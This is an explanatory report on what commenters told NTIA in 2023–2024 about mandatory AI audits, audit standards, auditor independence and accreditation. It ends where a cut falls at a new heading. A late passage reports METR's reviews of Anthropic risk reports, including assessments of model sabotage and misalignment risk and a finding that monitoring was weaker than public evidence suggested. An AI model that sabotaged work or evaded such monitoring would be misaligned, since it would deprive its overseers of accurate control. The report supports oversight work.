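# What commenters told NTIA about independent AI auditors and auditor accreditation, 2023–2024

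## The 2023 request for comment and who answered it

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, is by law the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023, it issued a request for comment (RFC), a notice that puts questions to the public. NTIA asked how companies could show outsiders that their artificial intelligence (AI) systems deserve trust, and in particular what part audits and certifications should play. It received more than 1,400 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) presented the agency's conclusions in March 2024. Ellen Goodman was the principal author, and NTIA staff helped draft the report.

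NTIA could recommend audit rules but had no power to impose them. Alan Davidson, who then headed the agency, described its job as thinking about "what the law ought to say" as well as what it does say (Davidson (2023), *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*). A binding audit requirement would have to come from Congress, a state or city, or a regulator with authority over the field. When the report appeared, Roll Call described its recommendations as likely to inform later decisions (*US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, 2024).

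### Why NTIA asked

Davidson announced the RFC at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023, and the text appeared in the Federal Register (2023) two days later. Comments were due by 12 June. Davidson mainly complained that AI systems are often opaque, so people outside the company cannot easily tell whether a system performs as claimed. The examples in his speech included mortgage-approval algorithms whose hidden biases led to more denials for communities of color, and hiring tools that screened applicants for "personality traits" in ways that violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

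In the notice, NTIA cited the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, and a New York City law that requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Several bills in Congress contained audit or impact-assessment provisions.

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and employers interview only the people near the top. The company advertises the software as accurate and fair, but a rejected applicant cannot check this, and the employer may not be able to either. Both lack AI assurance, which is evidence that gives outsiders justified confidence that a system works as claimed and is trustworthy.

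### The comparison with financial audits

On the web page for its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA compared AI audits to the financial audits that give people confidence in a business's accounts, and added that financial accountability had "required policy and governance to develop".

In a typical financial audit of a large US company, an independent accountant checks the financial statements that the company's managers have prepared and certified. The accountant also checks the internal controls behind the statements, applies published standards to both, and reports the result. Investors who will never see the company's books can rely on that report. Two private nonprofits set the standards for companies that sell shares to the public. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB),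 which Congress created in 2002, sets the standards for auditors. The PCAOB also registers audit firms, inspects them and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, oversees both bodies.

A financial auditor's opinion carries weight because it is backed by agreed standards, a body that oversees auditors, and penalties. AI had very little of this in 2023. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA contrasted finance, where auditing practices are relatively uniform, with reporting on companies' environmental and social conduct, where standards vary widely. It expected AI accountability to be varied too, at least in the near term, and added that consensus standards might be impossible to create for some features of trustworthy AI. The financial model is also changing. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026)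 reports that the Trump administration gave the PCAOB new leadership in February 2026, and that by May the board was collecting public comments as it reset its priorities. Many of the letters put AI near the top of the list.

### Seven terms that are easy to confuse

Commenters use "certification" and "licensing" each in more than one sense, which makes the comments hard to follow without fixed definitions. The table applies each term to the hiring tool.

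| Term | Meaning | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | A developer or deployer evaluates its own system | The company's engineers compare how often the tool recommends men and women |
| Audit | An outside party examines a system, or claims about it, against stated criteria | An outside firm makes the comparison and reports whether the tool meets the criteria |
| System certification | An independent body states that a system has met set criteria | The company receives a mark that it can show to employers |
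| Auditor certification | A credential shows that a person or firm is qualified to audit | The outside firm's staff pass an examination in testing hiring software |
| Accreditation | An authority formally recognizes a body as competent to audit or certify | An authority reviews the body that issues the mark and recognizes it as competent |
| Auditor licensing | The law reserves certain audits for approved persons or firms | An audit by an unlicensed firm does not satisfy the law |
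| Model licensing | A developer needs legal permission to build or release certain AI models | The developer of the language model inside the tool needs a permit; the auditor does not |

In its notice, NTIA cited a 2021 audit that tested a hiring tool's claim to satisfy the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law. Under that rule, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 35/50, or 70%, and the tool fails. If it recommends 42 women, the ratio is 84% and it passes. Passing this test doesn't show whether the tool treats disabled applicants fairly or whether its rankings relate to job performance. NTIA noted the concern that audits with too narrow a scope could create a "false sense" of assurance.

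When NTIA wrote the notice, "audit" had no standard definition. People often used "assessment" for a company's internal review and "audit" for an external one, but NTIA allowed that internal and external reviewers could each do both. Goodman later used "audit" only for independent evaluations. A commenter who praised audits in June 2023 may therefore have meant what the 2024 report would call a self-assessment.

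"Licensing" causes a different confusion. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, supported licensing for future highly capable models. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, wanted "professional licensure" for auditors. A country could adopt either proposal without the other. "Certification" causes the same confusion on a smaller scale. A hiring-tool company could truthfully advertise that it had hired a certified auditor even if the tool had failed the audit.

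### What the 34 questions covered

NTIA asked 34 numbered questions under six headings and told commenters that they need not answer all of them. It first asked what external and internal audits are each most useful for. It also asked whether the main value of audits and certifications is that they promote trust among outsiders or that they change how a company works internally (question 2). The answer affects policy. A careful self-assessment by the hiring-tool company might deliver much of the benefit if that benefit lies mostly in better internal habits, but it will probably not be enough if the aim is to convince applicants and employers.

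NTIA also asked which parts of the financial system offered "useful and achievable" models (question 12), which existing audit laws were most and least useful (question 14), and when and how often audits should take place (question 16). In question 18, it asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should carry quality assurance certifications at release. Part of question 30 was whether government should mandate accountability measures at all.

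The questions on barriers were the most practical:

- Question 24 asked what stands in the way of independent audits, "whether cooperative or adversarial". In a cooperative audit the hiring-tool company opens its models and processes to the auditor. In an adversarial one the auditor works without the company's help, for instance by submitting invented applications and watching how the tool ranks them.
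- Questions 21 and 27 concerned access to information, including whether nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets impede audits.
- Question 28 asked what audits cost and who should pay.
- Question 29 asked how the lack of measurable standards affects the uptake of audits.
- Question 15 raised the possibility that liability waivers might make credible audits easier.

None of the 34 questions was devoted to what makes an auditor independent or who should certify auditors. The closest was a phrase in question 1 about whether audits with different purposes need different credentials. NTIA raised both subjects in the introductory text, where it listed proposals that other people had made, including mandatory audits, a definition of "independence" for third-party audits, and auditor certifications. It wrote that it "particularly" sought input on these proposals and that people doing this work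 must be sufficiently qualified. Because a commenter could have answered the numbered questions at length without reaching the subject, the absence of auditor credentials from a comment is weak evidence of what its writer thought.

### Who answered

The record contains over 1,440 unique comments, and Goodman reports that an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves. About 175 came from organizations or people writing in an institutional capacity, and a few came from elected and other government officials. Of these 175, about 48% (roughly 84 comments) came from industry, including trade associations, about 37% (roughly 65) from nonprofit advocacy groups, and about 15% (roughly 26) from academic and other research organizations.

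Individuals mostly wrote about issues other than AI accountability. About 47%, or nearly 600 people, objected that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. NTIA largely left intellectual property out of its report because the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already working on it. Other common themes were malicious uses of AI and distrust of AI developers and policymakers. Some individuals did address accountability directly, including Murat Kantarcioglu, who wrote that accountability mechanisms should cover a system's entire lifecycle. But the detailed debate about auditors comes mainly from the 175 institutional comments, so it does not represent the views of 1,400 members of the public.

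It is also impossible to say how those 175 divided. On auditors, Goodman writes that "many" or "some" commenters took a position and names examples in the footnotes, but gives no count for or against. NTIA did count on at least one other subject, finding that more than 90% of organizational commenters noted the importance of privacy and data protection. No comparable figure exists for mandatory audits, auditor independence or accreditation. A count would have had limits, since commenters chose whether to respond and a single comment can represent one academic or a trade association with many members. Twenty-three state attorneys general, for example, filed a single comment.

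### Who stood to gain or lose

Many of the organizations had money at stake. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms, urged policymakers to treat the financial reporting system as "the gold standard". It also recommended requiring companies to disclose either third-party assurance of their AI or the lack of it. Such rules would create business for accounting firms. The profession has since been open about the opportunity. PCAOB's *Building Tomorrow's Audit*, an undated text addressed to auditors, describes a "tremendous opportunity" in AI assurance and says auditors can define the standards if they adapt quickly. Specialist audit providers such as Holistic AI and ForHumanity also filed comments, and could also expect more work from an audit requirement.

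Developers and businesses that use AI would bear the costs and risks of audits. The hiring-tool company would have to pay the auditor and provide access to its software, and a bad result might be made public. Employers who relied on the tool for recruitment would share some of these burdens.

The published categories do not separate these interests. An accounting firm that would sell audits and a software company that would have to buy them both count as industry, while ForHumanity, a nonprofit charity, provides audit services. The 48% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much of the record came from opponents of audit rules. Commenters' interests also do not reliably predict their opinions. Anthropic, an AI developer, recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. An interested party may also be right. PwC knows a great deal about how audits work, which is a reason to take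 its description of the financial system seriously and to look harder at its advice that AI should copy that system.

### The shape of the March 2024 report

NTIA's staff also met with interested parties and followed public discussions, and the agency did not treat the comments as votes. The report builds on President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which came out after the comment period had closed. Goodman organizes the material as a chain with three links. The first is information, in the form of documentation, disclosures and access to the system. The second is evaluation, in which evaluators use that information to carry out audits and red-teaming (adversarial testing for flaws). The third is consequences, which follow from the findings through liability, regulation or the market. For the hiring tool, the company would hand over records of how it trained and tested the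 software, an auditor would examine them along with the tool, and a bad finding could lead to a lawsuit, a regulator's order or lost customers. A failure at any link weakens the rest, since an auditor can establish little without access and a damning audit has no effect unless someone acts on it.

Davidson (2024) followed the same order in *Building an Ecosystem for AI Accountability*, when he presented the report at Yale Law School on 27 March 2024. He also returned to the comparison with finance, which has "a system of accrediting auditors and holding them responsible".

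The eight recommendations fall into three groups, which NTIA called guidance, support and regulatory requirements. Several would help auditors indirectly, by paying for test data and computing power or by improving what companies disclose. The seventh, on coordination across government, includes a role in auditor certification. Three directly concern auditors. The first calls for federal guidelines on audits and auditors, the third for work on how liability rules apply to AI, and the sixth for agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed.

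## Whether outside audits should be required, and against what standards

NTIA recommended that agencies require some independent evaluations, against the advice of several large trade associations. A few opposed a requirement on principle. The Developers Alliance, for instance, wrote that accountability measures should be voluntary and that companies should assess their own risks. Others accepted that outside audits could be useful but thought 2023 was too early to require them.

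### Why opponents called a requirement premature

TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, called mandatory independent audits "premature". AI auditing had no established credentialing regime like the one in financial services, and TechNet claimed that some sophisticated developers' internal programs "far surpass third-party options". It warned, without giving examples, that requiring audits could expose AI systems to security threats and trade secret theft, and produce inaccurate reports.

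BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, from a trade association of business-software companies, explains the reasoning more clearly. Auditors need criteria to assess a system against, and AI had few agreed ones. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published some guidance on managing AI risk, but several other standards were still in development. Two auditors could therefore test the same hiring tool against different benchmarks and reach different results. A company could then choose the auditor whose criteria and scope suited it best, and no professional body existed to hold auditors to ethical standards. If this is right, a legal requirement for audits would make companies pay for reports that outsiders could neither compare nor rely on.

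The HR Policy Association made the argument about employment, writing that no mature and accepted standards existed for auditing bias and fairness. It also wrote that mandatory audits might be burdensome, deepen mistrust of the systems and violate intellectual property rights. Databricks, a data and AI company, wrote that the audit ecosystem was not mature enough for mandatory third-party audits. That sentence closely matches a heading in the comment from BSA, which lists Databricks as a member, so the two should probably be counted as a single position.

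BSA's point about companies shopping for lenient auditors applies to voluntary audits too. It is an argument for common standards, and it weakens as those standards appear. BSA itself described outside audits as commonplace in cybersecurity, where standards are well established and customers often ask vendors for certificates.

BSA did ask Congress for one legal requirement, that developers and deployers carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. Companies would certify that they had done the assessments, keep the contents confidential, and give them to regulators on request during an investigation. BSA expected publication to make the assessments less thorough, which is plausible because engineers would have a reason to write less about the faults they find. But the rejected applicant in the hiring-tool example would still have to rely on the company's own claim that the tool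 is fair.

### What audits cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote that audits and assessments can cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". It expected software vendors to pass the expense on to their customers, and it feared that small firms would merge with others or stay out of the market. The Chamber gave no source for the figure, which covers self-assessments as well as outside audits. If the figure is right, it is also an argument against BSA's proposal.

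The Certification Working Group replied that audit costs are small compared with the cost of developing a system and with the technology's impact. Both sides can be right, depending on the company. If an audit costs $300,000, it would add 0.3% to the costs of a developer that spends $100 million on a model, but 30% to those of a startup that spends $1 million on a hiring tool. Protofect, another commenter, suggested tiers of auditing because costs vary with a company's size, the complexity of its data and the importance of AI to the product.

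Goodman concluded that the costs "can be managed". Commenters' suggestions for doing so included shared audit standards, so that each sector need not develop its own, and software that lets an auditor run specific queries on a dataset without obtaining all of it. Auditors could also build on a company's internal assessments. Nobody estimated how much these ideas would save, and both sides offered little hard evidence about price.

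### The case for a requirement

The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, wanted mandatory audits. It argued that self-certification does too little to protect workers and consumers, because a certificate generally shows only that a developer followed guidelines that the developer or its industry wrote.

Schwartz and Brookman (2023), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, asked for rigorous third-party testing of high-risk AI. They saw "very little incentive" for businesses to submit to audits voluntarily, even after repeated bad press. Their best example is facial recognition software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests for accuracy and bias. Amazon and Clearview AI refused for years to submit their algorithms, although Clearview eventually did. This weakens the argument that audits must wait for standards, since a public test existed and leading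 vendors stayed away because nothing required them to take part.

Schwartz and Brookman thought an audit requirement would not be enough. They wrote that audits must be part of an enforcement regime with clear legal standards, and that even well-resourced audits can fail when those standards are ill-defined. They also doubted that regulators had the staff to supervise the results, noting that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, employed fewer people than in 1979. BSA would have agreed that an audit without criteria is worth little. The two sides disagreed about whether the government should wait for criteria before requiring audits or write the criteria into the requirement.

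GovAI, a research organization, focused on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It recommended requiring developers of these models to commission outside audits both before and after deployment, because people may use a model in ways that nobody tested before its release. The audits would cover the model and the developer's governance, meaning its own controls and decision-making. GovAI acknowledged that few people were able to audit the most advanced models.

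### Neither side was uniform

PwC proposed that companies disclose whether they had obtained outside assurance, a middle ground between requiring it and leaving it entirely optional. This avoids forcing companies to buy an immature product, but it works only if customers care whether a company has obtained assurance. Anthropic went further than most of the industry by calling for mandatory adversarial testing, conducted through NIST or by researchers with access to the system. BSA's objection applies less strongly to such testing because testers can look for dangerous behavior without a complete set of criteria for passing. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before deployment.

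Some of the industry's harshest critics distrusted audits. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, published *Zero Trust AI Governance* in August 2023, two months after the comment period closed. They warned that regimes that rely mainly on audits tend to strengthen industry leaders, overburden small businesses and weaken regulators. They especially distrusted internal audits and audits by contracted vendors, which would include an outside firm hired by a company that makes hiring tools. They wanted companies to be required to prove that their products are not harmful. The Center for American Progress (2023) quoted a similar warning, that audit-based approaches risk "further entrenching power in the tech industry", and concluded that direct government regulation was necessary.

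These groups shared the Chamber's worry about small businesses but drew the opposite conclusion. They warned that a large company can absorb the cost of an audit and then use a favorable report to argue against stricter rules. Whether this happens depends on what else the law requires, so the warning applies more strongly to audits that replace regulation than to audits that are part of it.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research center that favors market solutions, complained that NTIA had neglected the accountability that markets already provide. Companies offer certifications and third-party audits voluntarily because these attract customers. Cybersecurity is a good example because business customers can refuse to buy from a vendor without a certificate. The argument is weaker for hiring, where the employer chooses the tool and the applicant bears the consequences, usually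 without being able to go elsewhere.

### What an audit should measure

Almost all commenters wanted better standards, though for different reasons. PwC objected to using the word "audit" without a generally accepted body of standards behind it, because readers can't then tell from the word how much work the auditor did, what the work covered, how much assurance the findings carry or whether the auditor was qualified. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with investors, thought that without mandatory standards, companies have an incentive to "social wash" their assessments, giving investors the impression of responsible AI without meaningful effort.

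The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out that standards often contain value judgments. For example, a standard for auditing bias may have to state how much a system's performance can differ by race or gender before the auditor calls it biased, and more technical work will not settle that number.

Suppose the company claims that its hiring tool satisfies the four-fifths rule for women, and an auditor finds that it does. Goodman notes that checking a claim like this lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer-protection law already provides remedies for false claims. NTIA could therefore recommend such audits without waiting for a full set of AI standards.

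When an auditor tests only a company's own claims, the company decides what is tested. If it promises only that the software "ranks applicants efficiently", an auditor could confirm this without learning whether the software discriminates. Protecting applicants requires criteria that do not depend on the company's advertising.

Suppose the auditor also finds that the tool overlooks 10% of qualified applicants without disabilities and 25% of those with disabilities. The auditor can measure this 15-point gap but cannot tell from the measurement alone whether an employer may accept it. Trail of Bits (2023), a security firm that audits software, argued that legislatures, rule-making bodies and regulators should decide acceptable levels of risk through a democratic process. That seems right, because an auditor who has to invent the threshold is making policy, and the company that pays for the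 audit has an interest in where the threshold is set.

An auditor also cannot always find the answer by examining the software alone. Princeton CITP (2023), a technology-policy center, wrote that assessing one element in isolation is not enough to judge the whole system. An employer that interviews the top 50 applicants may get a very different outcome from one that interviews the top five, even if the applicants are ranked identically.

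### NTIA's answer

Goodman largely agreed that standards were immature but did not think requirements should wait for them to mature. Standards bodies are slow, with ISO usually taking about three years from proposal to publication. They also hesitate to settle disputes about values and may not be equipped to do so. Many of their documents explain how to measure a risk without stating how much risk is too much. A company can follow such guidance and still run a system the public would consider unacceptable, so Goodman concluded that separate legal rules must set the norms and compel companies to follow them.

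Cost can also limit who takes part. Goodman calculated that buying the ISO and engineering standards commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700, which is little for a software company but can deter a small civil rights group. NTIA wanted government to widen access and include people affected by AI systems. Until agreed standards exist, auditors would have to earn trust by disclosing their methods and criteria.

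Goodman's list of what an audit should cover begins with whether the system performs as claimed and is fit for its purpose. An audit that only checks claims can stop there, but a broader one would also examine whether the company has reduced risks to an acceptable level, has adequate data and proper internal controls, and has documented and disclosed enough for others to judge.

The report's recommendation on requiring evaluations is cautious. Agencies would use existing or new powers to require them "as needed," and some systems should be evaluated both before and after release. Goodman thought it might not yet be feasible to require audits of every high-risk system, and that some requirements might need to start later. Davidson was blunter when he presented the report to journalists, saying that government ought to require independent audits, according to Roll Call.

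NTIA did not make a list of high-risk systems. Goodman thought it was difficult to designate them without considering the setting where people use them, but called the White House budget office's draft guidance for federal agencies a promising approach. That draft presumed that certain categories of AI affect rights or safety, and allowed exemptions based on context.

NTIA mainly answered the objection that audit requirements were premature by arguing that "forcing functions" would help the field mature. Auditors have little reason to train staff and develop methods while few companies buy audits, and companies have little reason to buy audits while the methods are poor. A requirement with a future start date could break this circle by giving auditors reason to expect demand. Goodman offered no direct evidence that this would work for AI, but the history of financial auditing partly supports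 the idea. PwC traced the first reporting and audit requirements for public companies to the 1929 stock market crash. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, was created only in 2002. Audits were therefore required decades before a mature system of oversight existed, though scandals such as Enron exposed serious faults in the meantime.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, rejected the whole approach. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), a short statement published the same day as NTIA's report, Omaar argued that the United States should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. That concern is reasonable, given how long standards take, but Omaar did not address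 in the statement the problem Schwartz and Brookman had described, that companies can decline a voluntary test.

### Audit laws since the report

Congress had not enacted a general requirement for outside AI audits by the end of 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they involve outside evaluators. This is closer to PwC's idea than to GovAI's. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, relied on impact assessments by the companies that deploy high-risk systems, much as BSA had proposed.

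The European Union has gone further, but unevenly. Its Digital Services Act requires annual outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies hiring tools as high-risk but lets their providers check their own compliance. It requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the supporting standards were late. The trade associations had warned NTIA of the same problem two years earlier.

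### New York City's hiring-tool law

The most direct test of a required AI audit is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The city solved part of the standards problem by requiring auditors to compare how often a tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The required comparison leaves out disability and age. The city also set no passing score, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule can satisfy the audit law once the employer publishes the figure, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

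Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, uses no such tool or has read the definition narrowly.

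Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's consumer and worker protection department, which had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants may never learn that software ranked the applications.

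## What makes an auditor independent, and who answers for a wrong audit

New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool only from an independent auditor. Its rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. An outsider can check this formal independence against contracts, payrolls and share registers. It is harder to check whether an auditor is independent in practice, meaning willing and able to report a bad result. An auditor with no prohibited ties may still want the client's business next year, or may see only the records that the client hands over.

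Goodman found little controversy over measuring independence by a professional standard. The engineers' association IEEE wrote that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". But commenters disagreed about which standard to use and how much any standard would achieve.

### The financial and European tests

ForHumanity and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy-policy think tank, wanted to use the definition of auditor independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the law in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it.

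Sarbanes-Oxley mostly works by prohibiting particular relationships between a public company and its auditor:

- While auditing a company, a firm may not also keep its books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, run its internal audits, perform management functions or sell it certain legal and investment services.
- Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the audit committee, a group of directors who are independent of management. The same committee hires the auditor and sets its pay.
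- The partner who leads the audit must step aside after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.

The Securities and Exchange Commission adds a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. Its rules also stop auditors from investing in their clients.

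The list covers bookkeeping and financial systems, so it would need rewriting for AI. A firm that chose the hiring tool's training data or set its cutoff scores would have just as strong a reason to overlook flaws in its own work.

The EU's Digital Services Act has an independence test that is easier to apply to AI audits. Auditors of the largest platforms must have no conflicts of interest with the platform or connected companies. In particular, they must not have sold any of these companies non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit begins, and must promise not to for 12 months after it ends. They may not audit the same platform under the act for more than ten years in a row, and their fee may not depend on the result. They must also have proven expertise and objectivity. Because the 12-month rule depends on what the earlier work was about, nobody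 has to list every kind of AI consulting in advance.

### Why a formally independent auditor may still be lenient

All these rules allow the company to pay its auditor. Some commenters warned NTIA against relying too heavily on formal requirements, because companies can "capture" the auditors they pay. Farley, a commenter, thought market incentives probably favor lax audits, if they have any effect, and wanted government to strengthen auditors' independence.

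BSA's worry that companies will shop for lenient auditors therefore applies even to auditors with no prohibited ties. Reputation could correct this if employers learned to ignore lenient auditors' reports, but an employer that already likes the tool may accept any favorable report. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, warned of "audit-washing" where incentives are wrong or auditors lack independence and access.

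Some of the best evidence about capture comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The economists made these changes together, so the result does not isolate the effect of funding. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a company manages AI risks well.

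Data & Society, a research institute, proposed to NTIA a similar remedy, "alternate funding for assurance work". For the hiring tool, that could mean all vendors pay into a fund and a public body assigns the auditors. NTIA recommended public support for independent evaluation through prizes, bounties and research money. This would pay for additional testing, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor for any audit the law required.

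Career prospects can compromise an auditor's independence too. Anthropic told NTIA that talent was concentrated in private AI labs, so an evaluator's next employer may well be a company they have examined. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule on former audit staff applies only to a few senior posts. A broader waiting period would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it could discourage good engineers from becoming auditors.

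Goodman saw the same trade-off in every independence rule. Stricter rules could leave too few qualified auditors and raise prices, while looser ones could make audits less effective. Mozilla had told the European Commission that few organizations were ready to audit large platforms and that many likely candidates had industry ties. Goodman hoped certification programs would increase the supply of auditors, but thought that openness about an audit's methods and goals might be the most important check on its quality.

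### What an evaluator can see and publish

Even an auditor who wants to be tough needs evidence. Schwartz and Brookman wrote that the kind of audit a researcher can do depends heavily on the information available. An auditor can test the hiring tool's rankings from outside by submitting invented applications, but needs internal records to check how the company trained the tool or whether its managers ignored warnings.

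A company that grants access voluntarily can attach conditions. Goodman noted that nondisclosure agreements could limit what red-teamers tell the public, which could make their findings less useful for accountability. But companies have legitimate secrets, including personal data and security weaknesses. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) favored government involvement in credentialing auditors, partly because it could reduce the security risks of giving them access.

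The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer the auditors' questions. A platform may remove confidential material from the published audit report, but it must send regulators the complete version with its reasons for the removals, so it cannot hide a finding from them.

Reviews of the most advanced AI models have depended more on the developer's consent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, grew out of a team at the research organization ARC. In its 2023 response to NTIA, ARC wrote that labs relying on internal audits should state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they would do if they found them.

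METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. For one earlier in 2026, about the risk that a model might sabotage work, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also had an internal version and a redacted public one. In October, METR published an assessment of the report's section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied solely on the internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after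 the company's feedback but kept its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would not have had this evidence. The unused veto also matters, because readers may never learn of a review that a company blocks.

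Anthropic changed its terms that month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, said Anthropic gave up its veto. The company can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified.

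Greater access did not immediately give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than those categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out.

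The public version of the August report left out details that the private version included. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

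METR's critics also question its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges argued that METR would probably fail an accountant's independence test. The ties are a reason for caution, but METR did publish criticism of Anthropic's report. Gyges also argued that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

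### Three candidates to audit the hiring tool

A consulting firm might advise a tool's maker and, eight months later, offer to audit the tool. Under the European test, the firm would have to wait another four months if its advice concerned the matters under audit, but not if it concerned office leases. Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits an auditor from providing the listed services during the audit, and related federal rules extend the ban to the period the audited accounts cover. By analogy, the firm could not audit the tool's results for the past year if it had helped design the tool during that year. New York's rule has no time limit, so a firm that helped develop the tool could never audit it.

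A start-up earns $600,000 of its $1 million annual income from the same maker. If the money comes from consulting on the tool, the European test disqualifies the start-up. If it all comes from earlier audits, none of the specific prohibitions clearly applies, although a regulator could still find a conflict under the general tests. This gap is serious because the start-up could lose 60% of its income over one honest but unwelcome report. The international ethics code for accountants addresses this dependence directly by requiring safeguards when one public-company client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years.

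An academic who has never worked for the tool's maker or taken its money passes all three formal tests on financial and business ties, even after signing an agreement that lets the maker block publication. If the audit finds that the tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants, the maker can keep that finding secret. The agreement would do much less harm if it protected only applicants' personal data and source code, and if a regulator received the full report.

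On these facts, the consulting firm's lack of independence is the easiest to fix, since waiting or hiring a different firm would solve it. The academic needs a better contract. The start-up needs other clients or another source of funding, which neither a waiting period nor a promise of objectivity would provide.

### Who should pay for a wrong audit

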